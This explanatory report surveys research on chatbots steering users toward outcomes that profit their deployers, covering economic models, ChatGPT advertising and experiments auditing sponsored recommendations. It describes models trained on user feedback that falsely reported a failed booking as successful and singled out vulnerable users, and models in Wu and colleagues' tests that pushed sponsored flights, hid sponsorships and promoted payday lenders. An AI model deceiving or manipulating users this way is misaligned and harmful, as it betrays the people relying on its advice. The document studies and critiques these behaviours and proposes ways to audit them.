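A chatbot can learn to influence its raters in ways that take only a conversation or two. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and failed, but the user couldn't see that the booking had failed. Users tended to react badly to an honest report, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of travelling.

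The setting closest to a preference shift involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoke for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave the rest of the conversation higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

Their result about targeting depends less on such details. In simulated therapy conversations, only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging bad habits. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their bad habits, while advising the others properly. An audit of average behaviour could easily miss this, and the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

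### Shifts in real users

The best field evidence for a preference shift comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, according to a passage quoted in a blog post on the study. The researchers detected no effect on users' party identification.

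This result is evidence against treating political views as stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, though party identity seems harder to change. X's formula at the time ranked each post by its predicted engagement, which could change opinions as a side effect, so the result doesn't show that the algorithm planned the shift.

Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on their views (Nature Asia, 2026). Those who had joined the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, and people can keep following an account after they leave the feed that led them to it. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms switched the algorithm off and found no political effect, but Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that those studies couldn't tell whether the algorithm had already shaped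 people's views. Users who have just left a recommender are therefore a poor substitute for users who never had one.

Chatbots can also change how much people want to use them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Hale and Summerfield, 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking chatbots, people's desire to continue diverged from how much they enjoyed the conversations. Their psychological and social health showed no discernible benefit, though a deployer that measured success by return visits would have judged the chatbots successful.

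Such changes don't require a system that adapts to each user. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask chatbots for advice every day for five days. Personalised chatbots affected how people sought advice and shared information, but several other changes came mainly from repeated use.

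## Why deployers gain from steering users

A deployer can earn money when a user buys a ticket, sees an advertisement or comes back next month. It has a reason to encourage whichever of these behaviours it earns money from.

### Five sources of income

As in the booking example, V is what a purchase is worth to the user, c is its price, B is the deployer's ordinary profit on a sale and r is the commission rate.

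| Source of income | Deployer's payoff | User's payoff | The payoffs diverge when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions | B + rc | V − c | The sponsor's product costs more or suits the user less |
| Advertising | Price per ad × ads seen or clicked | Usefulness of the answer and the ads − attention they take | The highest bidder isn't the most useful one |
| Own products | c − cost of supplying the product | V − c | The deployer earns more on its own product, but a rival's is better |
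| Time spent | Income per minute × minutes | Benefit − what the time was worth elsewhere | People stay longer than they would choose on reflection |
| Retention | Monthly income × months | Benefit − fees | People stay out of habit or attachment, or because leaving is hard |

A deployer paid a percentage commission earns more from expensive products even if every seller pays the same rate. If both airlines in the booking example paid 10%, the deployer would earn $60 on the $600 flight and $130 on the $1,300 flight.

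A deployer can earn money from advertising even if the user buys nothing. Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2024), in *Sponsored Question Answering*, propose an auction for chatbots. The system first writes an unpaid answer, then blends it with each advertisement separately. Advertisers bid to have their own blend shown, and the system picks the one with the highest score, which is its usefulness to the user plus the advertiser's bid.

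Suppose one hotel bids 2 and its blended answer has a usefulness of 5, while a second hotel bids 5 and its answer has a usefulness of 3. Adding usefulness and bid, the second hotel wins by 8 to 7, although its answer is worse for the user. It pays the lowest bid that would have matched its rival's total, which is 7 − 3 = 4. An advertiser with a less useful answer therefore has to pay more to win. This protects users only to the extent that the deployer can measure usefulness and chooses to give it full weight.

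A deployer that sells its own products can gain from steering users towards them without being paid by a sponsor. De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A model of biased intermediation*, report that the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own comparison-shopping site in search results. American and English authorities had earlier declined to penalise Google for related practices. The paper also cites a 2018 Forbes report that 85% of Amazon's customers choose the Amazon product that its voice assistant recommends. This figure suggests that a single spoken recommendation is valuable to a seller, but it doesn't show whether those customers would have been happier with something else.

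In *Controlling Sellers Who Provide Advice*, Pouyet, Martimort and colleagues analyse a monopoly seller that advises buyers on which of two products fits their needs. They find that the seller will investigate those needs and report honestly only if its profits on the two products stay within certain bounds. If a booking site earned $5 on basic travel insurance and $40 on the premium kind, it would have an incentive to tell most travellers that they need the premium kind.

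Time spent matters to companies that show advertisements throughout a visit. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube switched from ranking videos mainly by clicks to ranking them by watch time and session length. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, report two explanations for the switch. One is that clicks rewarded misleading titles, while watch time was better evidence that people valued a video. The other is that longer sessions have room for more advertisements. Both can be true, and a company has little reason to find out which mattered more while both support the same change.

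A deployer that wants to retain users has a reason to be honest, since a user who feels cheated may leave. But the deployer also gains from attachment that doesn't benefit the user, as with the relationship-seeking chatbots in Hale and Summerfield's trials.

### Steering a user who knows the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a company can gain from steering even a perfectly rational person who knows exactly what it is doing. Learning how a deployer chooses its recommendations therefore may not protect users. The paper's example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge, but the same calculation applies to a recommendation.

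Suppose a user is choosing between two hotels at the same price, and only one, the sponsored hotel, pays the deployer. The sponsored hotel is the better choice for 30 users in 100. The assistant can tell which users these are, but the users can't. Without advice, everyone books the other hotel, because it has a 70% chance of being better. A user will book the sponsored hotel only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being better.

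An honest assistant would sell the sponsor's hotel to 30 users. The deployer can do better by recommending it to all 30 of them and also to a share x of the other 70. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a recommendation is right:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

This is at least 0.5 if x is no more than 3/7. When x is exactly 3/7, the assistant recommends the sponsor's hotel to the 30 users it suits and to 30 it doesn't. All 60 book it, because the recommendation has an even chance of being right. The assistant tells the other 40 that the unsponsored hotel is better for them, which is always true.

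| Rule for recommending the sponsor's hotel | Users in 100 who book it | Users in 100 who get the better hotel |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 70 |
| Only when it is better | 30 | 100 |
| Always when it is better, and 3/7 of the time otherwise | 60 | 70 |
| Always, and users know this | 0 | 70 |
| Always, but users think the advice is honest | 100 | 30 |

Under the 3/7 rule, users do no better on average than if they had never asked. The advice helps 30 people find the sponsor's hotel and sends another 30 there even though it isn't the better hotel for them. The deployer hides nothing about the rule and makes no false claim, as long as users take "I recommend this hotel" to mean that it has at least an even chance of being better. If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, the rule isn't manipulation.

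The gain depends on how confident users must be that the sponsor's hotel is better before they book it. The sponsor's share of sales is the probability that its hotel is better, divided by the confidence users require, which here is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. If users required 75% confidence, the share would fall to 40%. If users preferred the sponsor's hotel before asking, the deployer would do best to tell them nothing.

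Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the sender can achieve as much with a bare recommendation, which the user then follows, as with an elaborate report. A deployer therefore loses no influence over a user of this kind when its chatbot reduces a page of hotels to one sentence.

The result relies on the strong assumptions, restated in a later review by Kamenica (2019), that people understand how the information was produced and respond to it rationally. It also assumes that the deployer is committed to its rule. A program that treats every user alike seems to commit the deployer, but users normally can't read the program. If they can't check it, the deployer will be tempted to recommend the sponsor's hotel to everyone, and a rational user who expects this will ignore the recommendation. A deployer with sceptical users could therefore gain from letting outsiders verify its rule.

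Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, under these assumptions, no other form of communication with the same rational listener gives the sender a larger gain. The deployer can gain more if users are too trusting, as in the last row of the table, where it sells the hotel to everyone and 70 users in 100 get the wrong one. The model also assumes that one company controls everything the user learns, so a second opinion could leave the user better off than the 3/7 rule does.

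### How much the adviser cares

Kamenica and Gentzkow take the sender's goal as given. In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011), the sender is an adviser whose goal depends on what sellers offer to pay. Two firms, A and B, sell through the adviser, who has private information about which product suits the customer. The firms set their commissions, f_A and f_B, and then their prices. The adviser also values a suitable purchase by an amount w more than an unsuitable one, where w could represent conscience, reputation or the risk of a fine.

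The adviser recommends A if the chance that A suits the customer better is at least

1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2w

Suppose hotel A pays an adviser a $130 commission and hotel B pays nothing. The adviser also gains an amount w if the booking suits the user. If w is $1,000, the adviser recommends A when it has at least a 43.5% chance of being the better fit, which is close to the 50% threshold for honest advice. If w is $200, a 17.5% chance is enough. If w is $130 or less, the adviser always recommends A.

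If B also pays $130, the commissions cancel out and the adviser recommends whichever hotel is more likely to suit the customer. In the model, this happens whenever the two firms have equal costs, however little the adviser cares about suiting the customer. An adviser who cares less simply receives larger commissions, because commissions influence that adviser more and each firm has to match the other's.

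Commissions can even improve the allocation of customers. A firm with lower costs makes more on each sale and can afford a higher commission, so more customers end up with the product that costs less to provide. Inderst and Ottaviani find that an adviser who cares a lot about suitability sends too few customers to the lower-cost firm, and one who cares little sends too many. Disclosure reduces both firms' commissions, because customers trust a recommendation less when they can see that the firm paid more for it, and the firm must then lower its price as well. Disclosure also reduces the lower-cost firm's market share, which helps only if that share was too large.

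These findings concern efficiency, meaning the total value that everyone receives minus the cost of production, rather than what customers gain. In the model, each firm charges exactly what its product is worth on average to someone who has received the recommendation, so customers break even whether the advice is good or bad. A regulator who cares mainly about customers may therefore judge commissions differently from one who cares about the whole market.

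The model assumes that customers are rational and correctly anticipate even hidden commissions. It also assumes that sellers compete while the adviser has no rival, and that nobody would buy without advice. Many real customers know less. Inderst and Ottaviani mention physicians who allegedly received more than $800 million from makers of hip and knee implants between 2002 and 2006. Probably few patients took such payments into account when they followed their surgeon's advice. It is also doubtful that the booking assistant's sponsors compete on equal terms, because the $600 airline doesn't pay a commission.

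### When favouring one seller helps the user

De Cornière and Taylor consider how sellers respond when they know that an intermediary favours one of them. Their answer depends on whether sellers' and consumers' payoffs are "congruent" or "conflicting". Payoffs are congruent if the changes that earn a firm more from its customers also make them better off, and conflicting if those changes make them worse off.

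Price is the obvious source of conflict between firms and consumers. An airline that knows the assistant will recommend it can raise its fare without losing as many passengers. De Cornière and Taylor find that under conflict the favoured firm charges more and consumers lose. Consumers lose even if the two flights were equally good before the assistant began to favour one, because the favouritism changes the fares.

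The interests of free websites and their users can be congruent. Suppose the assistant steers people toward one of two free travel guides funded by advertising. The favoured guide's publisher expects more readers, so it gains more from each improvement that makes readers stay, and invests more than its rival. De Cornière and Taylor show that consumers can then be better off than with an unbiased intermediary. But a publisher could also keep readers on the page in ways that don't help them.

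In the model, sellers compete, and at least some consumers rely on a single intermediary's advice to choose between them. This suggests asking both whether a recommendation is fair today and what the favoured seller will do with its extra customers. An auditor who checked only one day's recommendations could find two equivalent flights and miss the later rise in fares.

### Engagement and the impulsive user

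The models so far involve a company with something to sell. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), a platform aims only to make its users happy but still serves them badly, because it judges their happiness by how long they stay. A party host might make the same mistake by refilling an empty bowl of crisps when the guest hoped someone would take it away.

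Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side decides whether to visit, and gets an average value v from each item it still wants to see. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. The impulsive side finds each item irresistible with probability p, in which case the user moves on to the next item without thinking. The time each item takes would have been worth W elsewhere. The average session then has

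1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items. The first term counts the items the user wanted and the second counts those seen after the reflective side had had enough. The user's net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and if this is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average.

| Chance that an item is irresistible (p) | Items seen | User's net benefit |
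|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 1.5 |
| 67% | 7 | 0.5 |
| 71% | 7.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

As the platform makes its content harder to resist, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them. The content that maximises time on the site leaves the user with no net benefit, and content any harder to resist makes the user quit altogether. The platform sees this as a sudden loss of its most engaged users.

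Longer sessions can also be a sign that the user is better off. If the platform had improved its content so that the user wanted six items instead of five, sessions would also have averaged six items, but the benefit would have risen from 2.5 to 3. Someone who saw only session length couldn't distinguish this improvement from the case in the 50% row of the table.

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that some irresistible content may be good for users, since exciting videos may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If v rose by 0.08 for every 10 percentage points of p, the user in the example would do best when half of the items were irresistible. But time on the site would keep rising until p reached about 86%, where the benefit would again be zero. To know where to stop, the platform needs evidence other than time on the site, such as users' later reports of whether they were glad of the time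 they spent.

This model represents competition only through W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The user's reflective side can't control each click but correctly predicts how a whole visit will turn out, so no one keeps returning to a site that makes them worse off overall. Real people probably do keep returning to such sites sometimes, in which case their net benefit could fall below zero.

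The model also makes a company's motives harder to infer, because a platform that sincerely equates time spent on it with users' happiness would choose the same content as one that only wants to sell advertisements. Better intentions would help users only if the company also changed what it measures.

### How chatbots made money in 2026

Until recently, the main chatbots' consumer income came mostly from subscriptions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising a "last resort", according to Storyboard18. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, citing the cost of running its systems and the need to serve people who prefer not to pay. Its advertising platform opened in February.

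Advertising in ChatGPT grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on August 31 that it had reached an annual rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August. By October 21, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had used it and it was available in 89 countries. Advertisers' results may not have been as good as this growth suggests, since MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) mentions advertising agencies that complained the ads weren't performing.

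ChatGPT shows advertisements only on its free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month when PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* listed the prices. Plus, at $20 a month, and Pro, at $200, have no advertisements. Free users can also turn advertisements off by accepting fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and are always separate and clearly labelled. It says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. In Mordo and colleagues' auction, by contrast, the advertisement becomes part of the answer. What users write to ChatGPT does, however, affect which advertisements they see. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what a user is trying to do over several messages, runs an auction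 and places the sponsored message.

If OpenAI keeps its promise, no advertiser's bid affects an answer, which removes the most direct reason to steer users. A causal diagram can still contain a path from the answer through the user to the company's income. An answer that leads to another question gives OpenAI another chance to show an advertisement, and a conversation about buying a mattress is presumably worth more to advertisers than one about sleeping on the floor. Whether these incentives affect ChatGPT depends on what OpenAI rewards in training.

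Users can't easily check whether a company has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that they would need access to the training data or fine-tuning process to tell. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the advertisements. Those results are good for the business, but they don't show that users aren't being steered, because people can trust an adviser who is steering them.

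Answers and advertisements may also become harder to tell apart. In September, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers. In October, it said it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). In advertising, "native" usually means that paid material resembles its surroundings. A promise that sponsors don't influence the answers is harder to apply when the user is talking to the sponsor's own agent.

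Other companies had taken different positions by February 2026, when The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots* compared them. Microsoft had run advertisements and sponsored content in Copilot since 2023, and the AI search company Perplexity had tested them since 2024. Google, despite the ads in its AI Overviews, repeatedly denied wanting them in its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic broadcast a Super Bowl commercial in which a man asks a chatbot for advice and gets a plug for a dating site in the middle of the reply. Altman called the commercial "clearly dishonest", since OpenAI shows advertisements beside its answers and not inside them. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, already carried advertisements too, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*

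The Straits Times also describes firms that help brands appear in chatbots' unpaid replies, for example by adding scientific references or a list of common questions to the brands' websites. A chatbot that praises one of these brands may be giving bad advice, but this isn't steering, because its deployer earns nothing from the praise.

### What holds deployers back

Reputation is the restraint that economists mention most. *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, a Kellogg Insight summary of Inderst and Ottaviani's work, lists word of mouth, repeat business and real concern for the customer as reasons why most advisers don't simply recommend whatever pays them most. In the model, each of these raises w, as would a fine for unsuitable advice or a legal duty of loyalty.

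Concern for reputation deters steering only to the extent that users are likely to find out. Suppose a loyal customer is worth $500 in future profit to the booking site, and steering that customer to the expensive flight earns $130 today. Steering is profitable unless there is more than a 26% chance that the customer will discover it and leave. A traveller who compares fares afterwards may well notice a $700 difference, but one whom the assistant steered to a slightly worse hotel may never find out.

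Subscriptions weaken the link between a user's purchases and the company's income. A ChatGPT Plus user pays $240 a year whichever flight they take, so losing that user over one bad recommendation would cost the company more than a $130 commission brings in. Schneier on Security argues that AI companies will have to earn trust if they want people to keep paying for premium plans. But subscriptions still reward companies for keeping users, and a company can charge a monthly fee and also accept commissions.

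Users may not choose between deployers on the quality of their advice, even though asking a second chatbot about a hotel takes only a minute. Competition between deployers would then help users less than it otherwise would. Edelman and Wright's *Price Coherence* studies markets in which a flight costs the same on the airline's own site as through any intermediary. Buyers sensibly pick the intermediary with the best rewards or service and ignore the fees it charges the airline, because they don't pay those fees directly. An intermediary can therefore win customers by charging sellers more and spending some of the money on loyalty points. Edelman and Wright find that this can leave people worse off overall.

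The income from steering can also pay for something users want. OpenAI says that advertising helps it offer a free service, and ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users. For a person who can't afford a subscription, an assistant with some commercial bias may be much better than none. This benefit is a weaker justification for steering if the company could have covered the same costs with clearly separate advertisements.

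Sometimes the sponsor has the best product. A firm with lower costs can afford a larger commission, and in Mordo and colleagues' auction a more useful answer can win with a smaller bid. Even under the 3/7 rule, half of the people who book the sponsor's hotel are in the right one for them. A deployer could truthfully cite thousands of satisfied customers, but an investigator would still need to know what the assistant would have recommended to them if the other hotel had paid.

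## Detecting steering by varying who benefits

To find out whether an assistant recommended a flight because of a commission, an auditor can change who pays the commission, keep everything else the same, and see whether the recommendation changes. This counterfactual test avoids disputes about whether programs have intentions or beliefs, because the auditor only has to count recommendations.

### Swapping the sponsor

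The auditor first fixes the user's request and the list of flights, then tosses a coin before each conversation to decide which airline pays. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so the auditor needs many conversations. For either flight, the estimated effect of sponsorship is

effect = (share of conversations recommending it when its airline pays) − (share recommending it when the other airline pays)

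Suppose the auditor runs 100 conversations under each arrangement, and another 100 in which nobody pays.

| Who pays the $130 commission | Expensive flight recommended | Cheap flight recommended | Average price recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expensive airline | 70 | 30 | $1,090 |
| The cheap airline | 20 | 80 | $740 |
| Nobody | 25 | 75 | $775 |

The effect is 70 − 20 = 50 percentage points. For shares p₁ and p₀ measured over n₁ and n₀ conversations, the standard error is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀), which is about 6 points here. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 38 to 62 points. Detecting small effects requires much larger samples. If the shares were near 50%, the auditor would need about 770 conversations under each arrangement to measure the effect to within 5 points.

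An auditor who had only the first row couldn't tell how many of the 70 recommendations were due to the commission. The last row shows that the assistant would have made 25 of them anyway. The auditor can also use that row to estimate harm. Both commissions steer users, but the expensive airline's raises the average recommended price by $315, while the cheap airline's lowers it by $35.

The commission has to be a fixed sum. If it were a percentage of the fare, swapping the sponsor would also change how much the deployer earns.

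The order of the flights matters too. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with AI agents and found that the agents were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, and least likely to inspect those in the middle. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that in a mock online shop, a "Sponsored" tag made AI agents less likely to choose a product and an "Overall Pick" tag made them much more likely to. An auditor should therefore shuffle the order and swap the sponsor in the assistant's private instructions, without moving any tag.

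Experimenters often report the share of trials in which the favoured option wins, whichever option that is. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) nudged half of its agents toward one set of products and half toward another, so that any real advantage of either set would cancel out. If the nudge has no effect, the nudged product should win 50% of the time. This baseline is lower if some users buy nothing. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, which also sponsored each product in turn, the sponsored product won only 40% of the time under neutral instructions, because one in five simulated users could afford neither product.

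A deployer may still be steering users even if a test finds no effect. If both airlines pay a 10% commission, the assistant may favour the expensive flight because it earns a larger commission, and swapping the sponsors wouldn't reveal this because their rates are the same. The auditor would have to compare percentage commissions with fixed ones. Changing the instructions also wouldn't reveal a bias built in by training. If the deployer trained its recommender on last year's commissions, the auditor would have to repeat the training with the payments swapped. An average can also hide steering of a small group. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained, for example, singled out 2% of users.

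### Twenty-three models and one sponsored flight

Wu and colleagues did part of the randomisation that the full test requires. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's tendency to favour a particular airline couldn't produce a consistent bias toward sponsors. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and whether the model reasoned before answering. But the sponsored flight was always the expensive one, and every trial included a sponsor.

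It is therefore hard to tell from these rates how much sponsorship changed the recommendations. A rate of 50% could still reflect an effect of sponsorship, because there was little other reason to recommend a flight at twice the price. But some models might recommend the expensive flight to some users without any sponsor, so sponsorship may not account for the whole 50%.

Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time, Qwen-3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Claude's 28% averages 0% with extended reasoning and, by implication, about 56% without it. Two rewordings of the instruction to favour sponsors did not significantly change the models' choices.

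Wu and colleagues tested seven conflicts, starting with a choice between two flights. They used a smaller set of models for the last two conflicts.

| The model could | Result |
|---|---|
| Recommend the cheap flight or the sponsored one | 18 of 23 models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time |
| Book the unsponsored flight the user had asked for, or first bring up a sponsored one | Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight; GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast always |
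| Describe both flights evenly, or praise the sponsored one | Grok 4.1 Fast was more positive about the sponsored flight 96% of the time, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never |
| Disclose the sponsorship or leave it out | Models left it out 65% of the time on average |
| Give the sponsored flight's price or leave it out | Models left it out 21% of the time on average, and older models did so most |
| Solve a maths problem, or also advertise a study service | Every model solved the problem; Grok 4.1 Fast added an advertisement 47% of the time and GPT-5.1 never did |
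| Advise someone short of money with or without promoting a payday lender | Claude 4.5 Opus promoted one at most 1% of the time, every other model at least 60% |

Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights themselves. A check for lies would have passed every model, including those that hid the sponsorship most often.

Models recommended the sponsored flight to richer users 64% of the time and to poorer users 49% of the time. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Reasoning raised the rate for richer users by 17.5 points on average and lowered it for poorer users by 9, though the decrease could be due to chance.

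The prompts conveyed wealth through occupation, such as neurosurgeon or fast-food worker, but they also gave the two groups different reasons for travelling. Richer users wanted to attend a concert or a professional retreat, while poorer ones had to deal with an urgent problem at home or help a relative. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the purpose of the trip. A cleaner comparison would give both groups the same reason for travelling.

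The paper's figures are sometimes inconsistent. The rate at which Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight to poorer users is 27% in the introduction, 0% in the results section and 8% in the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because its rates of 8% for poorer users and 65% for richer ones are the only pair that matches both the reported average of 37% and the reported gap of 57 points. The rates at which Claude 4.5 Opus brought up the sponsored flight are 28% for poorer users and 50% for richer ones in the text, but range from 56% to 90% in the table. These errors don't affect the broad result, but they make comparisons between individual models less reliable.

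*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the experiment only shows models following instructions. It points out that Wu and colleagues told the models to favour sponsors, and that the users never asked about sponsorship. The experiment is not evidence that OpenAI or Google steers anyone, but any deployer could write the same one-line instruction, and the results are a reasonable guide to what its users would get if it did.

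Obedience also explains only part of the results, because models given the same instruction behaved very differently. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. A deployer that added such an instruction would still have to test whether it worked.

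### Weighing the user against the company

Wu and colleagues also ran trials that stated the commission rate and the user's wealth, to estimate how much each mattered to a model. They used logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a choice, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Their equation is

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c₀ − c₁)/(wσᵤ) + γrc₁/σ_c

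Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ is the price of the cheap one, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The standard deviations σᵤ and σ_c put the user's loss and the company's gain on a common scale.

If β is positive, the model recommends the sponsored flight less often when it would cost the user a larger share of their wealth. If γ is positive, the model recommends it more often when the commission is larger. For Gemini 3 Pro, β was 2.57 and γ was 0.01. A change of one standard deviation in the user's favour therefore multiplied the odds of recommending the sponsored flight by e^2.57, or about 13, while the same change in the company's favour left them almost unchanged. For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the two multipliers were about 2.2 and 1.4. Nearly every model that reasoned before answering responded more to the user's wealth than to the commission.

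The published table evidently reports the intercept α as a probability, although α is a log-odds in the equation. The table gives Claude 4.5 Opus an intercept of 0.00 and a perfect fit, which is possible only if the model never recommended the sponsored flight. A log-odds of 0 would mean that the model recommends that flight half the time when the other terms are zero. The appendix also labels a very similar column as probabilities.

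The figures for Grok-4 Fast indicate that the intercepts are probabilities rather than log-odds. Its intercept is 0.79, and its average log-likelihood, a measure of how well the equation predicts the model's choices, is −0.51. If 0.79 is a probability, the intercept alone gives an average log-likelihood of 0.79 ln 0.79 + 0.21 ln 0.21 = −0.51, which matches. If it is a log-odds, the base rate is 69% and the result is −0.62. The intercept of 0.33 for GPT-5.1 therefore means a base rate of 33%, not 58%.

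A model can have a large β without caring about the user. A salesperson interested only in commission would also avoid recommending a ticket that the customer can't afford. Models recommended the expensive flight 21% of the time when users could afford only the cheap one, and 31.5% of the time when users could afford neither. Concern about the user's debts is unlikely to explain that increase.

γ could also be small even if the model strongly favours the sponsor. The instructions favoured the sponsor in every trial, so the intercept combines any effect they had with any tendency of the model to favour expensive flights. Trials in which the cheap airline was the sponsor would separate the two effects.

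### Three errors and a request for a table

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with two of the original models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They first wrote their own program from the paper's description, but the program contained three errors that affected how it collected or judged the models' replies.

- A second language model acted as judge and classified each reply, but the program gave it too little room to write. It used up its allowance on private reasoning, so every verdict came back as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%.
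- Some models returned their answers in a part of the output that the program didn't read. It stored these replies as blank and never judged them.
- The judge could see the models' private reasoning, which repeated the phrase "sponsoring partners" from their instructions. It took this as disclosure to the user, so the measured rate of concealment was 3% instead of roughly 96%.

A company that made the first error while auditing its own assistant would have concluded that it had almost no problem. Even after Maier and colleagues had corrected the program, the measured rate depended on the judge. On the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47% with GPT-4o as judge, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. The judges agreed less on whether a reply had concealed the sponsorship, so the original 65% for concealment is less certain than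 the finding that models recommend sponsored flights.

When GPT-4o judged the responses, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to richer users, though the difference was statistically significant for only three.

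Maier and colleagues also claim to have closely reproduced the regression intercept for GPT-3.5, with 0.81 against the original 0.86. The apparent match is a coincidence, because their figure is a log-odds, equivalent to a base rate of 69%, while the original is a probability of 86%. The 17-point gap between these rates doesn't show that the replication failed, because the two regressions measured wealth and commission differently.

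The underlying counts are more informative. At a 1% commission, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 15% of users with $500 and 93% of users with $200,000. At a 20% commission, the figures were 10% and 90%, so the size of the commission barely affected the model's recommendations. The missing control matters because the model might well recommend the expensive flight to nearly all rich users even with no sponsor, as it did when the company earned only 1%.

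Maier and colleagues then tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their message. The table gives the average rate of sponsored recommendations for each of the four versions they tried.

| The user asks the assistant to | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing extra | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
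| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request worked according to all three judges. For GPT-4o, it worked better than a private instruction to serve only the customer, which lowered the rate from 45% to 26%.

The title *Just Ask for a Table* overstates how much the table helps. The successful request also told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. No version asked for a table without also saying how to choose a flight. A traveller who would pay extra for a better airline may therefore get less protection. The table also can't include a flight that the deployer has left out of the assistant's list.

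Maier and colleagues found that payday lenders came up in 958 of 1,000 replies from open-weight models and in all 200 from the OpenAI models. They searched for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would count as promotion. They read 30 random replies and estimated that such errors affect less than 2% of replies. A sample of 30 is too small to establish this, because even if it contained no errors, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

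### Favouring the company that made the model

In the flight experiments, the model had instructions to favour a sponsor. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour the company that made them without such instructions, by changing only the company named in an otherwise identical question.

| Task | What the researchers swapped | Result |
|---|---|---|
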